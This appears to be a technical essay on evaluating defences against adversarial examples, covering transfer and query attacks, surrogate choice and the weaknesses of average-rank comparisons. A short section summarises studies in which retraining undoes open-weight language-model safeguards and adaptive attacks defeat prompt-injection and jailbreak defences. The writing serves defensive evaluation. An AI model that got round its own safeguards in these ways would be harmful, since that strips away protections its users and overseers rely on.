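Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. Against defended targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by 6.42 points on average. For BASES, an attack that also queries the target, they raised it from 1.26% to 12.55% against Swin-L, still only about half the rate of white-box AutoAttack. Against an undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35.19 points on average. The gradients of robust targets also aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when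 the models' designs were very different.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, seem to contradict part of this. They made examples on four small networks, each with ordinary and with adversarial training, and tested them on eight larger designs, also in both versions. The average accuracies of the targets were:

| Surrogate | Defended targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
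| Defended | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Defended surrogates were again much better against defended targets, but they were also slightly better against undefended ones. The difference probably comes from how strong the attack was relative to the surrogates' training. Awad and colleagues used an attack budget of 16/255, two to four times as large as in the other two studies. They had trained their defended models against perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of that budget, so these surrogates were only mildly robust.

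Two results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the budget matters because an attack that fails on the surrogate has little to transfer. With a budget of 16/255, PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time. With a budget of 4/255, PGD fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 32.2% of the images, even using that model's own parameters, and the same attack transferred to an undefended ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

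Awad and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture influence the models. In their example, an adversarially trained network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. An attack on the robust network can damage the visible features that other networks also use if its budget is large enough, but may barely affect them if the budget is small. At that small budget, an attack on an ordinary surrogate still finds small texture changes that fool other ordinary networks. This explanation fits all four studies, but it remains a hypothesis because none of them varied the budget and the surrogate's training separately.

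Results for the LGV attack support the idea that a surrogate's robustness weakens attacks on an undefended target. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before generating adversarial examples, which may undo some of that robustness. In Djilani and colleagues' test, LGV succeeded against the undefended target 87.39% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 81.34% with a robust one, a far smaller drop than for most other attacks.

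The studies agree about defended targets, which matter most when testing a defence. On robust networks, Wang and colleagues found that plain PGD (5.8% average success at 4/255) transferred about as well as OPS (5.9%), the strongest specialised transfer attack they tried. A test with simple attacks and well-matched surrogates may therefore be harder to pass than one with sophisticated attacks and ordinary surrogates.

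*TransferBench*, by Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about attacks that combine several surrogates. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these attacks were weaker than reported when the testers used less convenient surrogates or robust targets. Testers can therefore overestimate a defence by using a weak surrogate, or an attack by using a convenient one.

Zhou and colleagues probably used separate networks for LADDER's test examples, and they do not describe those networks as defended. If the networks were undefended, the grid may overstate the robustness of all the adversarially trained models in it. A stricter test would include surrogates trained with each defence being compared. This is easy to do for LADDER because Zhou and colleagues have published their code, which an attacker could also use to train such surrogates.

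### Is it worth hiding the defence?

Because matching the target helps the attacker, Fenaux and colleagues ask whether a provider should hide the fact that a model is defended. They treat the choice as a game. The attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate, the provider picks a defended or undefended model, and the attacker's payoff is the model's error rate. For one attack on ImageNet, the error rates were:

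| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the provider always uses a defended model and the attacker knows this, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. Suppose instead that the provider secretly uses an undefended model with probability q. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

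58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy therefore gains the provider 0.34 points. The largest gain for any single attack in the study was 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, secrecy gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can harm security. But the effect is tiny compared with the accuracy lost when an attack uses a well-matched surrogate. A provider gains much more from testing against defended surrogates than from hiding the defence.

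### Query attacks find other weaknesses

Even with perfectly chosen surrogates, a transfer test is a poor guide to how a defence will fare against an attacker who can query the target. On the defended ResNet-50, Square, which uses the scores the model returns for each class, succeeded more than five times as often as the best transfer attack from an ordinary surrogate. SignFlip, which uses only the final label, succeeded 4.29% of the time on the same network. Returning labels without scores may therefore protect a service considerably, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

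Brau and colleagues found that refining transfer-attack examples with a few queries to the target model brought little or no benefit over methods without this refinement. A provider should therefore test a full query attack separately, rather than assume that a transfer attack with some queries can stand in for one.

Transfer attacks and query attacks can call for opposite training settings. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) reports that lowering the learning rate (the size of each parameter update in training) improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

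They explain this through smoothness. A model is smooth if its gradient changes little as the input moves. High learning rates tend to produce smoother models. Surrogates are typically smooth too, so their gradients are more similar to those of a smooth target and attacks transfer more easily. But smoothness also makes it harder to find a small change that fools the model. If g is the gradient of the loss at an image, c is the increase in loss needed for a mistake and σ is the greatest curvature, any successful perturbation δ has a length of at least

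c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, this minimum is 0.375 for σ = 0.5 and 0.25 for σ = 1. Doubling the curvature therefore lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change, if the query attack can find it. A provider who chose a learning rate using only transfer tests might make the model easier to attack through queries.

Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that balance the two risks, and found the best compromises for models whose training and predictions are spread across several computers. LADDER's comparison uses the same learning rate for all methods on a given dataset, so this effect is unlikely to explain the differences between the methods.

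### An attacker who adapts to the defence

Whether an attacker is fixed or adaptive also matters when the attacker wants to learn secrets from a shared model instead of fooling it. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that shares a model that predicts which customers will open a long-term deposit. A competitor wants to know whether more than 5% of the customers in the bank's training data have defaulted on their debts.

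In the usual attack, the competitor trains many similar models on data with known default rates, then trains an attack model to infer the default rate from a model's parameters (white-box) or answers (black-box). Earlier defences changed the bank's model to confuse one fixed attack model, but a real competitor could train a new one after seeing the bank's changes.

Yang and colleagues therefore train the defence against an attacker who responds. This attacker gives more weight to training examples that resemble the bank's current model. If Fᵢ stands for the parameters or answers of the i-th of N similar models and F for those of the bank's model, its weight is

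rᵢ = N · K(Fᵢ, F) / Σⱼ K(Fⱼ, F),

where K is close to 1 for similar models and falls towards 0 as they differ. The bank then adjusts its model to increase the attacker's error while still predicting deposits well, the attacker recalculates the weights and retrains, and the two repeat this until the bank's model settles.

The test used 45,211 customer records from a Portuguese bank. In each of 100 random splits, the provider received 25,000 records and the attacker received the rest. Guessing would be right about half the time. Training the defence against a responsive attacker instead of a fixed one cut the attack's success rate from 0.60 to 0.55 in the white-box setting and from 0.61 to 0.52 in the black-box setting.

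The responsive defence therefore brought the attack close to chance, but the attack had not been very successful before. If each rate comes from the 100 splits, the improvements are five and nine models, and a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about five percentage points. The results suggest that training against a responsive attacker helps, but they don't establish by how much. The final model may also be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts in some other way.

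### Safeguards in language models

Researchers have found similar problems with safeguards for language models that anyone can download and retrain. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two methods meant to survive further training. A safeguard that had looked durable could fail after modest changes to the tests, including a different random seed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that brief retraining undid leading methods for removing harmful knowledge. Attacks that changed a model's internals also gave a cautious estimate of how well it would resist held-out, prompt-only attacks.

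Defences against malicious prompts have done little better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The higher rates are for a determined attacker with ample resources, so a casual one would probably succeed less often.

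## How is an average rank worked out, and what speaks for it?

An average rank reduces a model's row in a results table to one number, the mean of its ranks in the test columns, where 1 is best. For model j, it is

Rⱼ = (1/nⱼ) · Σᵢ rᵢⱼ,

where rᵢⱼ is the model's rank in column i, nⱼ is the number of columns in which it has a result, and the sum runs over those columns.

### The SVHN grid by hand

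Under FGSM on SVHN, LADDER's accuracy of 26.80% is lower than that of the PGD-trained (34.20%), JSMA-trained (28.40%) and Song-trained (28.00%) models, so LADDER ranks fourth in that column. Ranking the other columns in the same way gives this table:

| Model | Clean | FGSM | JSMA | PGD | CW | Song | AutoAttack | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 28/7 = 4.00 |
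| FGSM-trained | 8 | – | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 29/6 = 4.83 |
| JSMA-trained | 6 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 23/6 = 3.83 |
| PGD-trained | 9 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 8 | 1 | 25/6 = 4.17 |
| CW-trained | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 | 3 | 26/6 = 4.33 |
| Song-trained | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | – | 6 | 24/6 = 4.00 |
| LADDER_cavRandom | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 41/7 = 5.86 |
| LADDER_Random | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 48/7 = 6.86 |
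| LADDER | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 26/7 = 3.71 |

The last column matches all nine average ranks that Zhou and colleagues report. Subtracting 1 from a model's average rank gives the number of models that do better than it in each column, on average. For LADDER, that number is 2.71.

Steady results improve an average rank more than occasional wins do. LADDER has the best average without coming first in any column. The PGD-trained model comes first in three columns, but it is last on clean images and under Song and colleagues' attack.

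### Columns that some models skip

Because the calculation skips withheld cells, different models' ranks are averaged over different columns. LADDER's lead over the Song-trained model depends on this. In the six columns where both have results, each model's ranks add up to 24, an average of 4.00. LADDER's average improves to 3.71 because it also came second under Song and colleagues' attack, where the Song-trained model's result is withheld.

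A missing result also affects the other models' ranks, since every model that would have finished below the missing one moves up a place. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, found no agreed guidance on missing results. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, warn that ignoring them can bias a comparison. They propose averaging over every place the missing model could have taken, treating each as equally likely.

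In an SVHN column with eight results and one gap, the missing model could have ranked anywhere from first to ninth, so it gets rank 5. A model with observed rank r gets r + r/9, because r of the missing model's nine possible places are above it. Recalculated this way, the SVHN averages are 4.02 for LADDER, 4.19 for the JSMA-trained model, 4.32 for the undefended model and 4.40 for the Song-trained model. LADDER stays first, and the undefended model, previously tied with the Song-trained one, moves ahead of it.

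This method assumes that nothing is known about the missing result. In LADDER's grid, the missing model would probably have done well, since it trained on that attack. But the test is meant to measure performance on unseen attacks, so a neutral rank is a reasonable compromise.

### Ties

When two models have the same accuracy, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, follows the usual statistical convention and gives both the average of the places they occupy, so the ranks in a column of k models always add up to k(k + 1)/2. According to Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, competitions usually give tied entrants the better place instead, so two joint winners both rank first.

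Zhou and colleagues evidently used the competition rule for ties. On CIFAR-10, LADDER and LADDER-GAN both score 75.84% under JSMA, and the published averages can be reproduced only if both get rank 3 and the next model gets rank 5. Under the statistical convention, both would get 3.5, which would raise LADDER-GAN's average from 3.86 to 3.93 and LADDER's from 4.00 to 4.07 without changing their order.

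On MNIST, the treatment of ties changes the order. LADDER ties with the undefended model under Song and colleagues' attack and with the CW-trained model under AutoAttack. Giving tied models the average of the places they share raises LADDER's average rank from 3.29 to 3.43. LADDER_Random has no ties and stays at 3.29, so LADDER drops from joint second to third.

### Averaging over attacks or over datasets

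Demšar averages over datasets, so each dataset contributes one rank per method. Each of LADDER's published averages covers a single dataset, so it compares particular trained networks on one kind of picture without showing whether a training method would do as well on a different problem. If an unlucky random start weakens one network, it may affect all seven of that network's columns.

*Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning? (2026)*, a benchmark for image models, averages ranks at two levels. It ranks the models on each metric, averages these ranks within each task and then averages over the tasks, so extra metrics for one task do not give that task more weight.

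Something similar works for LADDER. Seven models appear in all four grids. Ranking them on each dataset by their published average ranks, with tied models sharing places, and then averaging over the datasets gives:

| Model | SVHN | MNIST | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| JSMA-trained | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.88 |
| CW-trained | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
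| Undefended | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.63 |
| Song-trained | 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4.38 |
| PGD-trained | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.50 |
| FGSM-trained | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.50 |

LADDER looks stronger by average rank than in any single grid, because each of its rivals does poorly on at least one dataset. The undefended model still ranks above three of the five rival defences.

### What speaks for ranks

The main argument for ranks is that they need no common scale. Demšar cites doubts about whether error rates from different problems are comparable, and if they are not, their average means little. Even when every result is a percentage, the models' scores vary far more in some columns than in others. On SVHN, accuracies range over 22.4 points under AutoAttack but only 2.7 points under Song and colleagues' attack. In a mean of accuracies, AutoAttack would have about eight times as much influence on the differences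 between models, whereas ranks give the two columns nearly equal influence.

Demšar makes an exception for closely related problems, where averaging the raw results can make sense. The columns of one LADDER grid are arguably closely related, since they all measure accuracy on the same task. The argument from scale is therefore stronger for comparisons across datasets than within one grid.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) show the problem in *What are the best systems?* with an invented example in which three systems do six tasks and lower scores are better. On three of the tasks, system C is best and system A is worst. But scores on one of the other tasks run from 10 to 15, while no score elsewhere exceeds 5. A does best on that task, so it has the lowest total, 16.72 against 20.23 for C. Adding up ranks instead puts C first, with 11 against 13 for A.

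They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks, with a known true order, and multiplied all the scores on one task by a constant. When the systems were close in quality, a factor of 2 was enough to raise the mean's error above 90%. When they were further apart, it took a factor of 7. The ranks did not change, because multiplying all the scores on a task by the same positive number preserves their order. The mean's large error suggests that they had also reversed the order of the systems on the rescaled task, since doubling the scores on a correctly ordered task could hardly reverse the final ranking.

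Ranks also limit the influence of any one extreme result. In another simulation, Colombo and colleagues reversed the order of the systems on some of the 20 tasks. The mean's error passed 75% after two to five reversed tasks, depending on how far apart the systems were. Combining the ranks from all individual test items reached the same error after five to ten reversed tasks, and ranking within each task before combining the tasks reached it after ten or eleven. The reversed scores were spread at least as widely as the genuine ones, which put the mean at a disadvantage. LADDER's procedure differs a little from both rank methods because it ranks overall accuracies rather than results on individual images.

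CelebA is a real example of the same effect. In the six columns where LADDER and the CW-trained model both have results, LADDER is more accurate in four, by 2 to 9 points. The CW-trained model leads by 15.7 points under PGD and by 19.4 under AutoAttack. These two leads give it a higher mean accuracy, 67.7% against 65.2%, but LADDER has a much better average rank, 3.29 against 5.67. Demšar argues that people generally prefer a method that works well on as many problems as possible, which favours LADDER here. A provider who mainly fears PGD might prefer the CW-trained model, since ranks ignore the size of each lead.

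An average rank is also simple to explain, and Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, attributes its popularity largely to this. He imagines three algorithms tested on five datasets. One comes first once and second four times, which gives it an average rank of 1.8. Another comes first twice and third three times, which gives it an average rank of 2.2. The latter has more wins but a worse average rank.

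Average rank also has a mathematical justification. Wiesenfarth and colleagues point out that ordering the methods by average rank gives the single ranking closest to the rankings in all the columns, if closeness is measured by the squared differences between ranks.

Ranks can also make a leaderboard harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who trains a language model on some of the datasets used to test it. They calculate how many datasets the developer would need to train on to reach first place, assuming a perfect score on each. On a benchmark of 57 subjects, the median was 16 if the leaderboard used mean accuracy and 44.5 if it used mean win rate, the average share of models that a model equals or beats. On another benchmark with 24 tasks, the medians were 13 and 22.

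When there are no ties or gaps, mean win rate orders models the same way as average rank, so the result applies to both. A perfect score on one dataset can raise a model's mean score a lot, but it can raise the model's rank on that dataset only to first place. LADDER's withheld cells already block the most direct version of this manipulation. Even so, HELM, a prominent evaluation project for language models, used mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models take part.

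In practice, ranks and scores often lead to similar conclusions. *ScoringBench (2026)*, which tests models that make predictions from tables of data, compared rankings by average rank with rankings by average standardised score and found a mean correlation of about 0.97. Colombo and colleagues found that the same system came first by rank and by mean score on each of three language benchmarks, but on one of them the system that came third by mean score came sixth by rank.

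They also recomputed the rankings from random subsets of the tasks. The rankings based on ranks stayed closer to the full result than those based on means, especially when the subsets contained between a quarter and three-quarters of the tasks. This is useful for testing defences, because no test can include every attack. However, the subsets came from the same benchmarks as the full set, so the finding is weaker evidence about an entirely new kind of attack.

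*OpenMHC (2026)*, a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, uses average rank as a check on a score that measures the size of each improvement. If a model does well on both, its high score does not come only from large gains on a few tasks.

### Could the differences be due to chance?

Even if nine models were equally good, their average ranks would differ somewhat by luck. The Friedman test asks whether the observed differences are larger than luck would usually produce. It starts from the assumption that all k methods are equivalent, so that each has an expected average rank of (k + 1)/2. It then measures how far the actual averages are from this value:

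χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ Σⱼ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4 ],

where N is the number of datasets. A large value means that at least some methods probably differ. The test does not require results on a common scale or a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

A significant result does not show which methods differ, so researchers often follow it with the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference

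CD = q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) ),

where q comes from a table and grows with the number of methods, because more comparisons create more opportunities for a lucky gap. More datasets reduce the critical difference.

Demšar works through an example with four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. Their average ranks are 3.143, 2.893, 2.000 and 1.964, whereas equivalent versions would each be expected to average 2.5. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, enough to conclude at the 5% level that the versions are not all equivalent. But the gap between the best and worst average ranks is only 1.18, below the Nemenyi test's critical difference of 1.25, so that test does not identify which versions differ.

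For LADDER's SVHN grid, k = 9, N = 7 and q = 3.102 at the 5% level, so

CD = 3.102 × √(90/42) ≈ 4.54.

The average ranks in the table span only 3.14, from 3.71 for LADDER to 6.86 for LADDER_Random (the rounded figures give 3.15). By this standard, no two models in the grid differ significantly. A less strict test, which compares one method chosen in advance with each of the others, has a critical difference of 3.99, still more than the span. With nine models, the Nemenyi test would need 15 columns for a gap of 3.14 to be significant, and about 10,000 for LADDER's lead of 0.12 over the JSMA-trained model.

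These figures are only illustrative, because the SVHN grid breaks the test's assumptions. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, state that the columns must be independent, but FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are closely related and every column uses the same trained networks. Seven related columns contain less information than seven independent ones, so a correct threshold would probably be higher than 4.54. The formula also assumes a complete table, but five of the nine models have a withheld cell. Demšar's rule of thumb for the Friedman test is more than ten datasets and more than five methods, but the grid has only seven columns. Benavoli and colleagues advise against the Nemenyi test altogether, because its result for two methods depends on which other methods are included.

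The comparison across datasets fits the assumptions better, since the four datasets contain different pictures and use different networks. For the seven models in that table, the Friedman statistic is 13.3, just above the 5% threshold of 12.6. Only LADDER and the FGSM-trained model differ by more than the critical difference of 4.50, at 4.75 ranks apart. With only four datasets, both thresholds are rough approximations. The FGSM-trained model is also a weak baseline, probably because of how it was trained. LADDER and the undefended model are 1.88 ranks apart, less than half the critical difference.

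## What does an average rank hide?

An average rank depends only on the order of the models in each column. Two models can differ by 0.01 or by 20 percentage points without any change in their ranks, and a model can rank well under an attack that fools it almost every time. The average also gives every column the same weight, whether or not its attack works.

### The size of a difference

On CIFAR-10, LADDER has an average rank of 4.00 and the PGD-trained model has 4.17. Six columns contain a result for both. In the table, a plus sign means that LADDER is ahead:

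| Column | LADDER | PGD-trained | Difference in points | Difference in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.92 | 79.12 | +6.80 | +3 |
| FGSM | 58.26 | 70.71 | −12.45 | −2 |
| JSMA | 75.84 | 75.70 | +0.14 | +2 |
| CW | 53.92 | 72.15 | −18.23 | −4 |
| Song | 29.85 | 23.92 | +5.93 | +5 |
| AutoAttack | 47.75 | 69.37 | −21.62 | −3 |
| Mean accuracy, total places | 58.59 | 65.16 | −6.57 | +1 |

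The PGD-trained model is 6.57 points more accurate on average, but LADDER is one place ahead when the ranks are added up. LADDER's 0.14-point lead under JSMA is worth two places, enough to cancel its 12.45-point deficit under FGSM. Its lead under Song and colleagues' attack is worth five places because the accuracies in that column are close together. If only these two models were ranked, each column would be worth one place, so the 0.14-point lead under JSMA would count as much as the 21.62-point deficit under AutoAttack.

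The order of the two models depends on that JSMA lead. If the PGD-trained model had scored 0.15 points higher under JSMA, its average rank would be 3.83 and LADDER's 4.14. Even if Zhou and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 0.15 points would be only 15 images.

Average rank hides the margin by which one model beats another. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, proves that when no results are missing, average rank orders models the same way as win rate, which depends only on which model is more accurate in each comparison.

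Painsky objects that average ranks treat the gap between first and fifth place like the gap between 21st and 25th, although the gap between the lower places is often negligible. In LADDER's CIFAR-10 grid, the gaps between neighbouring places vary widely. Under AutoAttack, 1.74 points separate second place from third, and 31.56 points separate seventh from eighth. Under FGSM, the JSMA-trained model ranks one place above the PGD-trained model by 0.01 points.

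Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call this problem "magnitude-blindness". In one invented example, they compare three methods on 40 datasets. On the 30 easy datasets, method C scores 95.2% and method A scores 95.0%. On the ten hard ones, A scores 94% and C scores 35%. If every dataset follows these figures, C has an average rank of 1.5 and A has 2.5, even though A's mean accuracy is 94.8% and C's is 80.2%.

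Rajabinasab and colleagues accept that gaps on different datasets may not be comparable, but this matters less within a single LADDER grid.

Average rank ignores the size of differences, so it can make a defence look helpful when it lowers mean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LADDER has a better average rank than the undefended model, 4.00 against 4.57. It is more accurate in four of the seven columns, by 0.24 to 5.44 points, and less accurate in the other three, by 3.07 to 6.07 points. Its mean accuracy across all seven is 58.82%, slightly below the undefended model's 59.29%.

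### The worst result

Zhou and colleagues also rank the models in their white-box tests on MNIST, which cover five attacks and no clean images. The table adds each model's lowest accuracy to the published ranks:

| Model | Average rank | Lowest accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 2.80 | 9.02% | PGD |
| LADDER_Random | 3.00 | 8.52% | PGD |
| Song-trained | 3.25 | 17.13% | PGD |
| CW-trained | 4.00 | 1.41% | PGD |
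| JSMA-trained | 4.25 | 2.08% | PGD |
| LADDER_cavRandom | 4.80 | 4.60% | PGD |
| FGSM-trained | 5.00 | 76.28% | PGD |
| PGD-trained | 5.25 | 80.39% | JSMA |

The two models with by far the highest minimum accuracy take the last two places by average rank. LADDER comes third of seven under PGD with an accuracy of only 9.02%, because four others do even worse. The PGD-trained model comes last under JSMA and CW, despite accuracies of 80.39% and 86.71%.

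The ranking leaves out the undefended model, which FGSM and PGD each fool on more than 98% of the images. If included, it would have an average rank of 5.00, ahead of the FGSM-trained model (5.75) and the PGD-trained model (6.00), because it would come first under CW and fourth under both JSMA and Song and colleagues' attack.

The PGD-trained model's result under PGD is left out, so its lowest accuracy, 80.39%, is taken over four attacks, while LADDER's is taken over five. On the four attacks with results for both models, LADDER's lowest accuracy is 19.60%, under FGSM. The missing result therefore does not explain the difference, although a stronger attack might lower the PGD-trained model's accuracy too.

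Goodfellow (2018) argues in *New CleverHans Feature* that a defence has failed if it does badly against even one attack available to the attacker. Attackers choose the most effective attack, so good results against several weaker ones do not help.

He adds that even the lowest accuracy in a row can overstate a model's robustness, because an attacker may use a different attack on each image. Suppose one attack fools a model only on the first of two images and another fools it only on the second. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 0%.

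The MNIST table limits how much this could matter. The PGD-trained model misclassifies 19.00% of the images under FGSM, 19.61% under JSMA and 13.29% under CW. If the three attacks altered the same digits, together they would fool it on at most 51.90% of them, which would happen if no digit fooled it under more than one attack. Its accuracy against an attacker who can use all three would therefore be at least 48.10%. LADDER's accuracy against the same attacker would be at most 19.60%, its accuracy under FGSM alone, so the PGD-trained model would be more robust to this combination of attacks however much the errors overlap.

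In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting errors image by image. They consider it unhelpful to report that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, particularly if one of the attacks is weak. They also require both defences to be tested under the same threat model. FGSM, JSMA and CW limit changes to an image in different ways, so combining them only makes sense if the attacker may use all three. That assumption suits a provider who doesn't know which attack to expect.

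### How much each column counts

Clean accuracy is one of seven columns in LADDER's average rank and one of six in each rival defence's, so its weight is one seventh for LADDER and one sixth for the others. The number of attacks in the test determines these weights, regardless of how often the provider expects an attack.

The CIFAR-10 comparison shows how much this choice matters. LADDER is 6.80 points more accurate than the PGD-trained model on clean images, while the PGD-trained model is 9.25 points more accurate on average under the five attacks that both faced. If a share p of the inputs is adversarial and these attacks are equally common, the two models get the same number of inputs right when

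6.80(1 − p) = 9.25p,

which gives p ≈ 0.42. LADDER does better if attackers alter less than 42% of the inputs. Averaging the six columns equally amounts to assuming that they alter five inputs in six, or 83%.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that even a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm. A provider in that situation might prefer no defence. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model is more accurate than LADDER both on clean images and on average over the same five attacks.

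Attack columns that do no harm act as further clean columns, which helps to explain why the undefended model ranks above the PGD-trained one on SVHN, MNIST and CelebA. Removing Song and colleagues' attack on SVHN, and CW, Song and colleagues' attack and AutoAttack on MNIST, changes the average ranks as follows:

| Model | SVHN, published | SVHN, without Song | MNIST, published | MNIST, without the three attacks |
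|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 3.71 | 4.00 | 3.29 | 3.75 |
| PGD-trained | 4.17 | 3.40 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Undefended | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3.57 | 4.75 |

On SVHN, removing one ineffective attack moves the PGD-trained model into first place and LADDER from first to joint third. The PGD-trained model had come last against that attack, with an accuracy of 96.69%. On MNIST, the undefended model stays ahead of the PGD-trained one, but its lead shrinks from 3.43 places to 1.25.

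Testers should check every model before dropping an attack's column. On CelebA, Song and colleagues' attack does not hurt the undefended model, but the FGSM-trained model's accuracy falls from 89.40% on clean images to 54.95%, and the PGD-trained model's from 89.55% to 59.55%. Dropping the column would hide a serious weakness in these two defences.

Overlapping tests cause a similar problem in other benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compares 51 models on 12 benchmarks and shows that averaging correlated benchmarks inflates the combined scores. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) estimated each model's ability from its scores, then added copies of existing tests to a collection of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when benchmarks had equal weights, and by 0.63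 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions had less weight.

Lin and Lin also found that this correction can backfire when models have results on different benchmarks, because a group of related tests then counts more for some models than for others. LADDER's grid has the same imbalance. The related attacks FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make up three of LADDER's seven columns (43%), two of six (33%) for the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained models, and three of six (50%) for the other rivals.

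### What withheld cells do to the score

Withholding a cell worsens a model's average rank if the model would have ranked better in that cell than its average. This is likely the case for most of LADDER's rivals.

On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained model would overtake LADDER in average rank if its accuracy under PGD were above 63.85%. It would then rank third or better in that column, which would improve its average to 4.00 or less and worsen LADDER's to 4.14. The PGD-trained model would probably exceed 63.85%, since it reaches 70.71% under FGSM and 69.37% under AutoAttack, both of which are closely related to PGD.

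Filling in all the withheld cells gives a similar result. If every rival came first under its own training attack, the PGD-trained model would average 4.29 and LADDER 4.71. A test on unseen attacks should still exclude these results, but LADDER's narrow lead over the PGD-trained model probably depends on excluding them.

Replacing ranks with plain mean accuracies creates a different distortion. On MNIST, the PGD-trained model averages 87.63% over its six columns, and LADDER averages 85.05% over seven. LADDER's extra column is PGD, where it scores only 49.20%. Over the same six columns as the PGD-trained model, LADDER averages 91.02% and ranks higher.

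A missing result can hurt a model's average rank while helping its mean. Suppose the PGD-trained model scored 81% under PGD on MNIST. That would put it first in that column and improve its average rank from 7.00 to 6.14. But 81% is below the model's current mean, which would fall from 87.63% to 86.68%.

The simplest remedy is to compare two models only on the columns they share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also limits direct comparison to models with results on the same benchmark, but it estimates a common scale so that other models can be compared too.

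Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from four language benchmarks to test how much the treatment of missing scores matters. They then ranked the systems by the plain mean of the remaining scores and by their own rank-based method. The two methods gave the same best system only 10% to 52% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The scores missing from LADDER's grid are not missing at random, so these figures may not apply to it.

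### When consistency is enough

One could argue that average ranks are meant to summarise consistency, not safety. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* uses them to measure how consistently a model performs relative to the other methods. It also reports each model's rank on every task, since an average can lose detail.

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) shows that average rank favours consistent models by adding imaginary models to TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models on 51 tabular datasets. A model that came sixth on every dataset would have the best average rank, while one that came first on slightly more than half of the datasets and last on the rest would not reach the top ten.

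Tschalzev and colleagues conclude that average ranks help in choosing a dependable default model. RealMLP, for example, led TabArena when the benchmark first appeared. It matches the best performance on only two datasets, but it rarely does much worse than its competitors. Someone who needs one model for many ordinary prediction tasks may reasonably prefer it to a specialised model that often fails.

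The reply holds when nobody chooses the tasks to exploit the model's weaknesses and a middling rank still means acceptable performance. Neither condition is met in the white-box tests on MNIST. Tschalzev and colleagues count a failure only when a model is significantly worse than the median model on a dataset. The median accuracy of the seven ranked models under white-box PGD is 8.52%, so LADDER's 9.02% would not count as a failure.

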